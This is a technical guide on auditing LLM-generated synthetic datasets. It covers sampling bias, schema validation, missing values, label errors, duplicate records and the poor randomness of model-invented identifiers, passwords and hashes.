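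Models may repeat certain numbers because those numbers are common in their training text. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* suggests this for 7 and 42 but does not count how often they occur. Evidence from *base models*, which have not yet had the further training that makes them follow instructions, suggests that this is not the main cause. If number frequencies caused the problem, base models should have it too, but most have it only mildly. Asked for a digit from 0 to 9, the base version of OLMo 3 7B gave each digit between about 6% and 14% of the time, while the version trained to reason gave the digit 3 in 69% of its answers.

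Ansari compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and the tuned version was less uniform in every pair. The base models needed a different prompt format because they don't follow plain requests reliably, but the next experiments make it unlikely that format explains the result. Jang and colleagues measured OLMo 2 after each stage of its training. Its average distance from the requested distributions rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.442 after a last stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. Additional training does not always increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 trained much further on code scored slightly better than its base model (0.168 against 0.203), while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540.

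They also varied the strength of instruction tuning directly. They took the change $\tau$ that tuning made to the base model's weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$, scaled it by $\alpha$, and used the weights $\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\tau$. With the prompt held fixed, Qwen2.5's distance rose from 0.198 at $\alpha = 0$ (the base model) to 0.459 at $\alpha = 1$ (the tuned model) and 0.519 at $\alpha = 1.25$, which exaggerates the tuning.

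In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that the effect arises because the people who judge answers during preference tuning favour text that feels familiar. They found this bias in preference datasets. In a simplified mathematical model, rewarding familiarity raises each answer's original probability to a power greater than 1, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the power is 5, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 32 times as likely. Collecting more judgments doesn't help if the judges share the bias, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also points out.

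This explains why answers become concentrated, but not which number they concentrate on. Raising probabilities to a power keeps their order, so the tuned model's most likely number should be the same as the base model's. That was true of only three of Ansari's 15 pairs. For gemma-3-4b, 17 was slightly less likely than average before tuning and practically certain after it. Preferences also can't be the only cause, because Jang and colleagues found the same decline in a Mistral model whose published training used example answers and no human feedback. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on examples could make answers either too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the data.

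Mixing the output of several models would help with integers from 1 to 100, where their favourites differ, although the result would have several spikes instead of one. It would do little for small ranges, where most models share a favourite. Ansari found that most tuned models answer 3 when asked for a number from 1 to 5, and 7 for a number from 1 to 10.

Researchers disagree about how much models also resemble one another in free text. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier paper compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor and a recipe, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much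 of the reported similarity to this effect, though some remained after a stricter comparison.

### What restores the spread

Asking a model for the distribution itself works much better than asking for one value at a time. Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that requested a single value, including a warning about the bias and step-by-step instructions for drawing at random. The average distance from the target stayed at 0.43 or more. When GPT-4o listed the probabilities and a script drew from them, the distance was 0.03. This is partly unsurprising because the prompt had already stated the target.

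Real survey questions are a harder test because the model has to supply the percentages. The researchers gave GPT-4o descriptions of 100 people and had it answer 100 questions as each of them. The distance between its answers and the results of Pew Research Center surveys averaged 0.46. In a subset where each combination of person and question was repeated 50 times, 57% of the combinations gave the same answer every time. Asking GPT-4o directly for the percentages reduced the distance to 0.22. A similar prompt from *Verbalized Sampling*, which requests several answers with a probability for each, did about equally well on these questions (0.23).

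Percentages don't help someone who needs a separate answer from each simulated person. For that case, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options and the phrasing of the question between calls, which reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. Changing only spaces, punctuation and an opening phrase had almost no effect.

Giving a model access to code can solve the problem completely, but it can also fail without any visible sign. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* tested Gemini models that could run Python, and they wrote reasonable code that called a random number generator. Such a generator computes its numbers from a starting value, the *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. The environment apparently started each run with the same seed, so every call returned the same result. Telling the models to take the seed from the current time helped,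 but Gemini 2.5 didn't always do it, and calls made at almost the same moment could still return the same result.

A more reliable method is to put a random number generated outside the model into each prompt and have the model convert it into a choice or value. In one example, the prompt contained the number 0.6394 and a list of seven colours. The model multiplied 0.6394 by 7 to get 4.48, rounded down to 4, and chose purple, which was in position 4 counting from zero. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for choices like this, but normally distributed values required at least 8 billion. When the models had to invent the random number, they chose some numbers too often and the bias returned.

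To avoid outside help, *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has the model write a random string and then derive its choice from the characters. It reports nearly ideal results on choices between a few options, especially with highly capable models. But *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) found that the strings are far from random, a weakness that also makes models repeat passwords. Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of 95 available characters, and Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began strings with "K7mP9xQ2".

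Their remedy is to have the model write two strings and compare them character by character, recording 1 where the first string's character has the higher character code and 0 otherwise. With the strings "K7m" and "a2Z", the comparisons give 0, 1 and 1. Read as a binary number, 011 is 3, and dividing by the 8 possible results gives 0.375. The researchers used 16 characters, which allows 65,536 results. A favourite character is equally likely to appear in either string, so its effect largely cancels:

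$$P(\text{bit} = 1) = \frac{1 - P(\text{tie})}{2}$$

This holds only if the two strings are independent, and they may not be if the model writes the second when the first is already in its context. For numbers that should be uniform between 0 and 1, the table gives the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and the uniform one. If 200 numbers were drawn at random from the uniform distribution, the gap would exceed 0.096 only 5% of the time.

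| Model | Direct request | One string | Two strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.717 | 0.241 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.268 | 0.184 | 0.082 |

A gap of 0.717 is about what Claude would produce if it returned the same number, near 0.72 or 0.28, on every call. Comparing two strings brought the other two models' gaps within the range expected by chance, but not Claude's. The method also evened out the positions of correct answers in multiple-choice questions. When asked directly, Qwen3.5-9B put the correct answer at C 63.9% of the time, but with two strings it used each letter between 24% and 26% of the time. The method also improved the shares for ethnicity and coat colour, but they still missed the targets.

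Guo and colleagues found that most of the remaining error came from the strings, and that generating the strings with an ordinary program reduced it further. Drawing the values in code is therefore simpler and more accurate for anyone who can run a program while generating records.

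## Checking structure, missing fields and labels

The first checks need only the batch, its schema and the original request. A short script can do most of them, but it should run on the model's raw output, because loading the records into a spreadsheet or cleaning them can hide several of the faults described here.

### The first pass

1. Parse each record, and keep the text of any that fail.
2. Count the fields in each record.
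3. Match the field names against the schema.
4. Check each value's type, and whether the schema allows the value.
5. Count the valid records and compare the total with the number requested.

Some tools silently repair faults. If a record gives `age` twice, Python's standard JSON parser keeps the last value and raises no error. Pydantic, a Python library for checking records against a schema, by default accepts the text "61" and converts it when the schema requires a whole number. The conversion is harmless, but it makes the measured failure rate too low. Pydantic's strict mode turns off this conversion.

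Counting fields is a quick way to find misaligned rows, but it misses a record that omits `weight_kg` and adds `weight`, because the total is unchanged. Small models often omit and add fields. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) had models copy facts from web pages into JSON records. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters left out an average of 1.9 fields per record and added 2.6, compared with reference answers from a larger model. In real requests they collected, mostly to GPT-4o-mini, the share of valid outputs fell from 98% to 20% once a schema had seven or more levels of nesting, a problem that flat table rows avoid.

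The final number of records needs checking because a model can return valid records but too few of them. In *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked four models for whole tables of invented survey respondents. Some outputs had too few rows, and others were prose instead of a table. Two Llama models with 8 billion parameters failed 15% to 58% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo almost never failed on the simpler surveys but failed moderately often on more complex ones.

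*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 more recent models on copying facts from a text into a JSON object. The median model's output fitted the schema 97.5% of the time, though there were exceptions, such as GPT-OSS-20B, whose output failed to parse in 13.2% of cases. The task was also easier in one respect, since each response held a single object, so models could not return fewer objects than requested.

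It is best to compare the number of items requested with the number returned for each request separately. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to write exactly ten exam questions from each of 14,192 clinical guidelines. It wrote 11 to 13 for 30% of the guidelines, fewer than ten for 2%, and none for 71 guidelines. The total was only 2.4% above the number requested, so the total alone would have looked about right. Another set of 214,648 questions included 16,131 multiple-choice questions without any options.

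A high pass rate means little if the schema is loose. *ForensicsData* (Chakir and Lahsen-Cherif, 2025) used five models to turn malware analysis reports into entries with a question, a context and an answer. On the first pass, 98.68% of the entries were valid, and the researchers corrected or discarded the rest. But the schema required only three text fields, and Pydantic accepts empty strings by default. The paper also reports only about 5,000 entries, although five models with about 300 reports each and five entries per report should have produced 7,500. Its table of malware families adds up to only 1,052 reports, so the shortfall probably comes mostly from reports that the researchers removed before generation.

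### Five kinds of gap

A value can be missing in several ways. In these six invented records, `prior_ops` is the number of operations a patient has had before.

| Record | Raw output | What the model did | After filling gaps with 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `"prior_ops": 3` | Gave a value | 3 |
| 2 | `"prior_ops": 0` | Gave a value | 0 |
| 3 | No such key | Left the field out | 0 |
| 4 | `"prior_ops": null` | Marked the value as absent | 0 |
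| 5 | `"prior_ops": ""` | Wrote an empty string | 0 |
| 6 | `"prior_ops": "N/A"` | Wrote a placeholder | 0 |

The raw output has four kinds of gap: an absent key, a null, an empty string and a placeholder. Cleaning replaces them all with a default of zero, which is indistinguishable from the real zero in record 2. Before cleaning, four of the six values were missing and the other two had a mean of 1.5. Afterwards, no values are missing and all six records would pass a schema check, but the mean is 0.5 and five of the six patients appear never to have had an operation.

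It is useful to distinguish the kinds of missing values because they have different causes. If the last few keys of a record are absent, the response may have hit its length limit. A null can be correct, for example as the date of a transfusion that never took place. Empty strings and text placeholders in a number column suggest that nothing enforced the field's type. Numeric placeholders such as -1 or 999 are harder to find because they pass a type check, so finding them requires a range check.

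Ordinary software can easily treat these cases as the same. Pandas, the usual Python library for tables, counts both absent keys and nulls as missing when it builds a table from JSON records, and does the same with blank cells and "N/A" when it reads a CSV file. The script should therefore count each kind of gap in each field before it builds the table. If a later step needs a number in every cell, an extra column can record which values were filled in.

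### What constrained decoding guarantees

*Constrained decoding* can prevent many of these faults. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe how it works. Before each token, the software uses the schema and the text so far to work out which tokens could continue a valid record. It sets the probability of all the others to zero, samples from those that remain, and repeats until the record is complete. The sampling formula from the previous section becomes

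$$p_i = \frac{m_i\, e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j m_j\, e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the schema allows token $i$ at that point and 0 if it does not. After `"sex": "`, only F and M are possible, even if another token has a much higher score.

Even the form is not fully guaranteed. Geng and colleagues tested several engines on 45 categories of schema features, and XGrammar let some invalid records through in 38 of them. OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of the schemas in a collection of large, difficult ones from GitHub, but its output complied with every schema it accepted. Support has probably improved since that test in January 2025, but a response that reaches its length limit will still break off in the middle of a record, so the validator should run anyway.

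Constrained decoding also doesn't make a value correct. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's outputs from text fitted the schema, but the best of the 21 models got only 83.0% of individual values exactly right. The strict scoring counted "United States" as wrong where the answer was "American", but other errors were real, such as a target age group of "25 to 35" where the speakers in a meeting said 15 to 35. When the researchers enforced the schema for three models on 115 meeting transcripts, value accuracy changed by between -0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

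Brach and colleagues discarded the records that didn't fit the schema, then checked 100 of the rest by hand. Of the 858 values in those records, 272 (31.7%) still needed correction.

With small models, enforcing a schema can make wrong answers harder to notice. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on simple puzzles. Enforcement raised the share of outputs that were valid from 61.5% to 100%, but it also raised the share that were valid but wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%. The share that were valid and right hardly changed (12.0% before, 11.0% after). Enforcement mostly turned errors that a parser would catch into errors that it would miss. In a separate test, one model's calendar entries were always valid, with or without enforcement, but enforcement lowered the share that were correct from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations,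 such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

Geng and colleagues found a small benefit instead. With enforcement, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on school mathematics rose from 80.1% to as much as 83.8%. Their schema had fields for both reasoning and the answer, while Ray's main test allowed only the answer. That may explain part of the difference in results, along with the size of the models. Putting the label last in a record would be sensible, so that the model writes the patient's details before choosing a label.

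In these extraction tasks, a source text shows what each value should be. A synthetic patient has no source text, so wrong values are harder to find. Enforcing a schema can also make a model invent a value it would otherwise have left out. For example, if `transfusion` must be "yes" or "no", the model has to pick one. If the schema also allows null, the model can record the value as missing.

### Are the labels right?

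A script can check whether every record has a label and whether that label is an allowed class. This check would have revealed the `AppType` omissions in the Brighton study immediately. Variants such as "Yes", "Y" and "transfused" should be mapped to one class, and each change should be recorded.

Checking whether labels are correct takes more work. The most direct way is to have people label a random sample without seeing the original labels. If about 10% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 200 gives an estimate accurate to within about 4 percentage points. Smaller samples are much less precise. For example, one clinician reviewed 60 questions from an early version of the *MeditronFO* data and rejected ten, which is compatible with a true rejection rate of 9% to 28%. That rate includes questions rejected for unsafe, ambiguous or false content as well as wrong answers.

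Using a second language model to check labels is cheaper than using a clinician, and several recent studies have done so. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compared one model's labels with those of a model from another family on 1,065 items. In *SynthAVE* (2026), several models voted on labels for online shopping data and experts reviewed cases. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B answer each multiple-choice question eight times, and counted a miss only if none of the eight answers matched the label.

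| Study | Who made the labels | Share disputed or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* | A language model | 3.5% |
| *SynthAVE* | A language-model pipeline | 9.5% |
| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, new exam questions | gpt-oss-120b | 7.2% |
| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, guideline questions | gpt-oss-120b | 6.2% |
| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, existing exam questions | People | 5.6% |

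A disputed label may still be correct. Qwen also missed 5.6% of the human labels, so some of its misses on synthetic questions must reflect its own mistakes or ambiguous questions. Dropping every disputed question, as the researchers did with a similar test, therefore removes some that are correct but hard. Some wrong labels will also have passed, because a model guessing at random among four options would give the labelled answer at least once in eight attempts about 90% of the time.

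Two models can also agree on a wrong answer. *SynthAVE* first assumed that every label the voting models supported was correct, which gave an estimated accuracy of 92.6%. A check then found that 2.37% of those labels were wrong, which lowered the estimate to 90.5%. In the *MeditronFO* review, two language model judges each found only three of the six factual errors that the clinician had identified, and one of the four hallucinations.

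Raw agreement is misleading when one class is rare. Suppose 5% of patients need a transfusion, and two labellers each mark a random 5% of the records "yes". They will agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of the records without having read any of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026), people and a language model sorted 1,638 examples into eight classes with a kappa of 0.779. A weighted version, which penalises near misses less, gave 0.879. Only one person labelled each example, so these figures don't measure how often people would disagree with one another.

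When people can check only a few hundred records, a model can help choose which ones. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes a way to do this for two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas, where about 42% of the items examined had errors. Checking records chosen this way finds more errors per hour than checking random ones. But the error rate among records chosen because they look wrong is a poor estimate of the rate in the whole batch, so a separate random sample is still necessary.

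### Confident learning

Confident learning is a way to look for doubtful labels without a second labeller. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) proposed it for any kind of data and any classifier. The first step is cross-validation, which splits the records into, say, five parts, trains a classifier on four of them, uses it to predict the labels in the fifth, and repeats this until every record has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it. A classifier that had trained on a record could have memorised its wrong label.

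The next step sets a threshold for each class, which is the average probability the classifier gives that class among the records that carry its label:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \text{ labelled } j} \hat{p}_j(x)$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of records labelled $j$, and $\hat{p}_j(x)$ is the predicted probability that record $x$ belongs to class $j$. If records labelled "yes" get an average probability of 0.60 for "yes", then 0.60 is the threshold for that class, and a record labelled "no" that gets 0.75 for "yes" is a suspected label error. Counting the suspected errors for each pair of classes gives an estimate of how often one class is mislabelled as another.

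Confident learning can miss most of the wrong labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited a collection of real, not synthetic, scanned documents. With default settings, confident learning found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. It estimated that 2% to 6% of the labels were wrong, while the paper's review found 11.8%. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) explains that errors in the predicted probabilities can push a record to the wrong side of a threshold.

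Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the record's true class, but a language model may make the same mistake for every record of a certain kind. If it labels all patients over 70 as needing a transfusion, the classifier will learn that rule and its predictions will match the labels. Confident learning is therefore better at finding scattered errors than consistent ones. If the labels have no relation to the other fields, the classifier will do no better than chance, which is a clearer warning than any list of records flagged as possibly mislabeled.

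### Class proportions

Even if each label is plausible, the classes can be out of proportion, as with the multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was B far too often. Counting the records in each class and comparing its share with the requested or real proportion can reveal this. If each label is drawn independently, the count for a class with probability $p$ in $n$ records varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. In 1,000 records with a 5% transfusion rate, the expected count is 50 and the standard deviation is about 7, so chance could easily explain a count between 36 and 64, but not a count of 150.

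The script should count the classes before and after it removes invalid records. A record for a patient who had a transfusion may need extra fields for the date and the number of units, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Removing invalid records could therefore remove many of the positive cases.

*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) trained classifiers on labels from language models and found systematic failures on rare classes, which overall accuracy partly hid. A random sample of 200 records would contain only about ten transfusions, so checking a separate sample from each class is better.

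### When there are too few gaps

Real tables usually have missing values, so a synthetic table without any may be less realistic than one with some. A synthetic table will have none if the prompt requires complete records or the schema forbids nulls. A program developed on that table may crash or give poor predictions when a real record lacks a value, such as a patient's weight. Comparing the share of missing values in each column with the share in the reference data can reveal this problem.

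The pattern of the gaps matters too. Values are *missing completely at random* if every record is equally likely to have a gap. They are *missing at random* if the chance of a gap depends only on values that are present, for example if staff weigh fewer emergency patients and the record says who was an emergency. They are *missing not at random* if the chance depends on the missing value itself, as when heavier patients decline to be weighed. Deleting a uniformly random 5% of the weights gives the right number of gaps but reproduces only the first pattern.

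Some generators add missing values deliberately. YData's *LLM Synthesizer*, a commercial tool, lets the user set a missing rate for each column and blanks that share of the cells after the model has generated them. It doesn't blank cells in the columns that identify each record.

### Testing the checker with planted errors

A checker that reports no errors may simply not work. One way to test it is to plant errors in known places in a copy of the batch and count how many it finds. The planted errors should include misspelled field names, labels outside the allowed classes, labels swapped for wrong ones, and each of the five kinds of gap.

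The result also gives a rough estimate of how many errors remain. If the checker finds 40 of 50 planted errors (80%) and 20 real ones, the batch probably had about $20 / 0.8 = 25$ real errors, so about five remain. This assumes real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is often too optimistic because people tend to plant errors they have already thought of. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) tries to solve this by generating errors with a model trained on errors from 12 real datasets. Error detectors performed about as well on the generated errors as on real ones.

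YData's tool can also produce malformed values and references to records that don't exist. Its example breaks 3% of the links between transactions and credit cards. In 50 rows that is one or two broken links, or possibly none, so a test needs more rows or a higher rate. The tool creates malformed values by asking the language model for them, so nobody knows in advance how many there will be or where. A script that changes values and lists each change is a better way to measure a detection rate.

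The same test works for a language model used as a judge. In *ForensicsData*, Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the entries, about a fifth of which it had also written. It passed all 5,000 on three of four criteria, including freedom from hallucination. Adding a hundred entries with deliberately false answers would have shown whether the original entries were that good or the judge was approving everything.

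## Finding duplicate records and repeated identifiers

A batch of valid, labelled records can still contain far fewer distinct cases than rows. Records can repeat in several ways, and a search for one kind of repetition can miss the others.

| Fault | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Same content, different identifiers | Cases 1042 and 2210 are the same patient | Hash each record without its identifier |
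| Same identifier, different content | Two unlike patients are both case 1042 | Count the identifiers |
| Near-duplicates | Two patients differ by a kilogram in weight | Measure how similar the records are |
| Copies of real records | A row matches a patient in the reference data | Search the reference data in the same ways |

Reading records one at a time won't reveal repetition between them. In *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) analysed the output of a system that extracted facts from 167,034 patient case reports. Each record was well formed, but 79.4% of the 2.51 billion tokens were redundant. Most of the repetition came from software that pasted the same case report into multiple records. Duplicates also made up 64% of the free text the model wrote.

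### Hashing each row

Identical texts always have the same hash, so counting hashes finds exact duplicates without comparing every record with every other.

1. Convert each value to the type and precision that the schema specifies.
2. Write the fields in a fixed order, with the same spacing and number format in every record.
3. Leave out the identifier and anything else that carries no content, such as a row number or the time of generation.
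4. Hash the resulting text and count how often each hash occurs.
5. Count the identifiers separately.

The first two steps are necessary because a hash function produces different hashes for `64` and `64.0`. *RFC 8785* defines a standard way to write JSON before hashing, with sorted keys and a single number format. It doesn't correct the values themselves, so "F" and "f" would still count as different.

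The third step takes some judgement. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, chooses the fields according to the task. For instruction-following examples, it hashes the instruction and answer together. The records of four invented patients below show the effect of leaving the identifier in. Each letter stands for a full hash.

| Row | `case_id` | Sex | Age | Height (cm) | Weight (kg) | Hash with `case_id` | Hash without it |
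|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1042 | F | 61 | 160 | 64 | A | P |
| 2 | 2210 | F | 61 | 160 | 64 | B | P |
| 3 | 1042 | M | 47 | 178 | 82 | C | Q |
| 4 | 3377 | F | 61 | 160 | 65 | D | R |

When the hash includes `case_id`, all four hashes differ and the batch seems to have no duplicates. Without it, rows 1 and 2 match. Row 3 reuses row 1's identifier for a different patient, which only the count of identifiers reveals. Row 4 is a near-duplicate of row 1, which no exact search will find.

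Hashing the rows without their labels finds records with the same content but contradictory labels. Hashing each long text field separately finds repeated passages in records that otherwise differ. In the clinical data, duplicates made up 70.6% of the tokens in the treatment recommendations but almost none of those in the patient summaries, so a single figure for the whole batch would have hidden the difference.

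The search for duplicates should cover the whole batch. A random 10% sample contains only about 1% of the pairs of records, so if a sampled record has one copy, the sample will usually not include that copy.

File compression is a quick check for repeated text, because compression software stores repeated passages only once. Gzip shrank the full clinical output to 5.9% of its original size, but the part without redundant text only to 22.5%. But a low figure doesn't prove duplication. The summaries also shrank to 19% of their original size on average, because they used similar phrasing.

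### When a repeat is evidence

Some repeats happen by chance. If $n$ identifiers are drawn at random from $N$ equally likely values, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair matches with probability $1/N$. The expected number of matching pairs is therefore

$$E = \frac{n(n-1)}{2N}$$

| Identifier | Number drawn | Possible values | Expected matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit number | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 |
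| Lottery ticket, six numbers from 49 | 200 | 13,983,816 | 0.0014 |
| 64-bit hash | 130,000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Random UUID (version 4) | 1,000 | 5.3 × 10³⁶ | 9 × 10⁻³² |
| SHA-256 hash | 693 | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷² |

A single repeat among 1,000 six-digit numbers means little, since the chance of at least one is about 39%. Four or more matching pairs would be suspicious, because that many occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. A value that occurs three times counts as three pairs.

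Even one repeated SHA-256 hash rules out chance. The 693 in the table is the total number of BankBot and Locker records in the Brighton study, where some hashes repeated. The records that share a hash either describe the same app or have invented hashes.

A UUID, a common format for database identifiers, has 128 bits. *A Comparative Analysis of Identifier Schemes* (2025) explains that version 4 fixes six of them and leaves 122 random. The figure for 64-bit hashes comes from *CASTILLO* (2025), a dataset of model responses that uses such hashes to label about 130,000 samples. Given that figure, the row hashes in the previous procedure can also be shortened without much risk of false matches.

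In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six current models 200 times each for a lottery ticket of six different numbers from 1 to 49. Every answer that could be read as six numbers was a valid ticket, so it would have passed a schema check. But GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 8 different tickets in 200 answers, and half of its answers were the same ticket. Grok 4.5 had the most variety, with 93 different tickets.

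Żatuchin sorted the numbers in each ticket before comparing them, so that tickets with the same numbers in a different order counted as duplicates. This mattered for Mistral Large, which listed its numbers in ascending order only 28% of the time. Any field that contains an unordered list, such as a patient's medications, needs the same sorting. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect on duplication. Grok gave 36 different tickets in 50 answers to a plain request for random numbers, but only 9 when the prompt mentioned a lottery.

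Some of these repeats may come from caching, where a provider stores an answer and returns it when the same prompt arrives again. The study did not check for this. When identical prompts produce many identical records, checking whether a cache was active can help identify the cause.

For the content of records, the values are not equally likely, and $1/N$ becomes the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible rows:

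$$E = \frac{n(n-1)}{2} \sum_i p_i^2$$

The number of matching pairs expected by chance can be large for a simple table. If the only columns are sex and an age from 18 to 89, there are 144 possible rows, and 1,000 records would have about 3,500 matching pairs even if every row were equally likely. Nobody knows the probability of each row in a realistic table, so the best baseline is the number of matching pairs in a random sample of real records. The sample must be the same size as the synthetic batch, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of records.

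Duplicate rates vary widely among real datasets. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports the share of test rows in each of 26 datasets whose features exactly matched those of another available row. The share rounded to zero for 17 datasets, but it was 9.1% for a dataset of spam emails and 29.3% for one of mammography results. All the repeated mammography rows had copies with both labels. A synthetic version of the mammography dataset with no duplicates or contradictory labels would therefore be unlike the real data.

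### What password tests reveal about invented identifiers

Passwords are a good test of how a model invents identifiers, because both should be long strings with no pattern. The security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, each in a new conversation, for *Vibe Password Generation* (February 2026). Each password looked strong, but only 30 were distinct, and one appeared 18 times.

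These requests used a temperature of 0.7. Their most common result appeared twice in ten requests at 1.0, the highest temperature Claude allows, and all ten times at 0.

The collision formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the number of equally likely values from the number of matches. In the published list of 50 passwords, 156 of the 1,225 pairs match. Dividing 1,225 by 156 gives about 8, so Claude's passwords repeated about as often as if each had been drawn at random from eight equally likely ones.

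Irregular estimated the strength of the passwords in bits, where each additional bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. A random 16-character password would have about 98 bits, and Claude's had about 27. Even 27 is too high, because the estimate adds up the uncertainty at each position as if the characters were independent, but Claude's characters mostly came in fixed sequences. An attacker who tried only the most common password would have succeeded 36% of the time.

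GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked passwords, extended the test to 40 models from 11 providers, with 200 passwords from each. Claude Opus 4.6 had the worst result, with only 35% of its passwords unique. The figure was 50% to 60% for the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and models in the GPT-5 family never repeated a password. The share of different values falls as a batch grows, because new requests keep returning old answers, so duplicate rates are comparable only between batches of the same size. Claude's 35% therefore doesn't mean it did worse than in the earlier, smaller test, where the figure was 60%.

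Values can be free of duplicates without being random. The GPT-5 family's passwords would have passed a search for duplicates but failed a test of randomness. GPT-5.2 used the pair "7!" in 52% of its passwords, and Llama 3.3 70B included the six characters "Gx#8dL" in 96%. Using these patterns, a simple statistical model could identify which language model had written a password, with 55% accuracy.

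### Testing whether hashes look random

Invented hashes can have similar patterns, which simple tests can find. The digits of a real SHA-256 hash behave like random draws from 16 equally likely values (0 to 9 and a to f).

*Long runs.* A run of eight zeros can start at 57 positions in a 64-digit hash, so its probability is at most

$$\frac{57}{16^8} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-8}$$

or 1.3 in 100 million. Among 693 hashes, the chance of finding one is about 1 in 110,000. Shorter runs are much less suspicious. There is about a 45% chance that a run of four zeros will appear somewhere in 693 real hashes. A person who looks for a long run of any digit, not just zero, should multiply the eight-zero probability by 16.

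*Uneven digits.* A chi-square test on the digits of all the hashes together uses this sum:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{d=0}^{15} \frac{(O_d - E_d)^2}{E_d}$$

Here $O_d$ is the observed count of a digit and $E_d$ is the expected count. The test has 15 degrees of freedom, because the total fixes the last count once the other 15 are known. Genuine hashes give a result above 30.6 about 1% of the time. In 693 hashes there are 44,352 digits, so each digit should appear about 2,772 times, and one that appears 10% too often would usually push the result above 30.6. Repeated hashes should be removed first, since 18 copies of one string would distort the counts. For UUIDs, the digits that contain the fixed bits should be left out.

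The digits of an invented hash can also be too evenly distributed. A hash made by writing `0123456789abcdef` four times has a chi-square of exactly zero. Irregular noticed that none of Claude's passwords used the same character twice, perhaps because a repeated character looks less random. In a real SHA-256 hash, a digit follows itself about four times on average, and only 1.7% of hashes have no adjacent repeats. If most hashes in a column have none, the column is almost certainly invented.

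The chance that any six-digit string appears in four or more of 693 real hashes is about 1 in 40,000, so a shared fragment like Llama's "Gx#8dL" would be easy to spot.

These tests can show that hashes are invented, but hashes that pass may still be invented. A string that a model makes up has almost no chance of matching the hash of any existing file. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a newly generated Ethereum address almost never matches an existing one for the same reason. Ethereum addresses have 160 bits, which allow about 1.46 × 10⁴⁸ possibilities, and SHA-256 allows vastly more.

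The main exception is a string that the model has copied. In *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a model took the identifier of a software update from a report and presented it as the SHA-1 hash of a malicious file. Because the identifier was real, no test of randomness would have caught the error. Checking it requires a database of known files, such as VirusTotal. In a synthetic dataset, even a unique, random-looking hash only labels the row, and nobody can use it to look up the app that the record describes.

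### Searching for near-duplicates

Language models are unreliable at finding near-duplicates. In *Lost in the Pipeline* (2025), general-purpose models found exact duplicates reliably but almost never found inexact ones. Newer models may do better, but ordinary software gives the same result every time and can handle far more records than fit in a prompt.

For text, the usual method is *MinHash*. It breaks each record into overlapping pieces, called shingles, and measures how many pieces two records share. This is the *Jaccard similarity*, the number of shingles in both records divided by the number in either:

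$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

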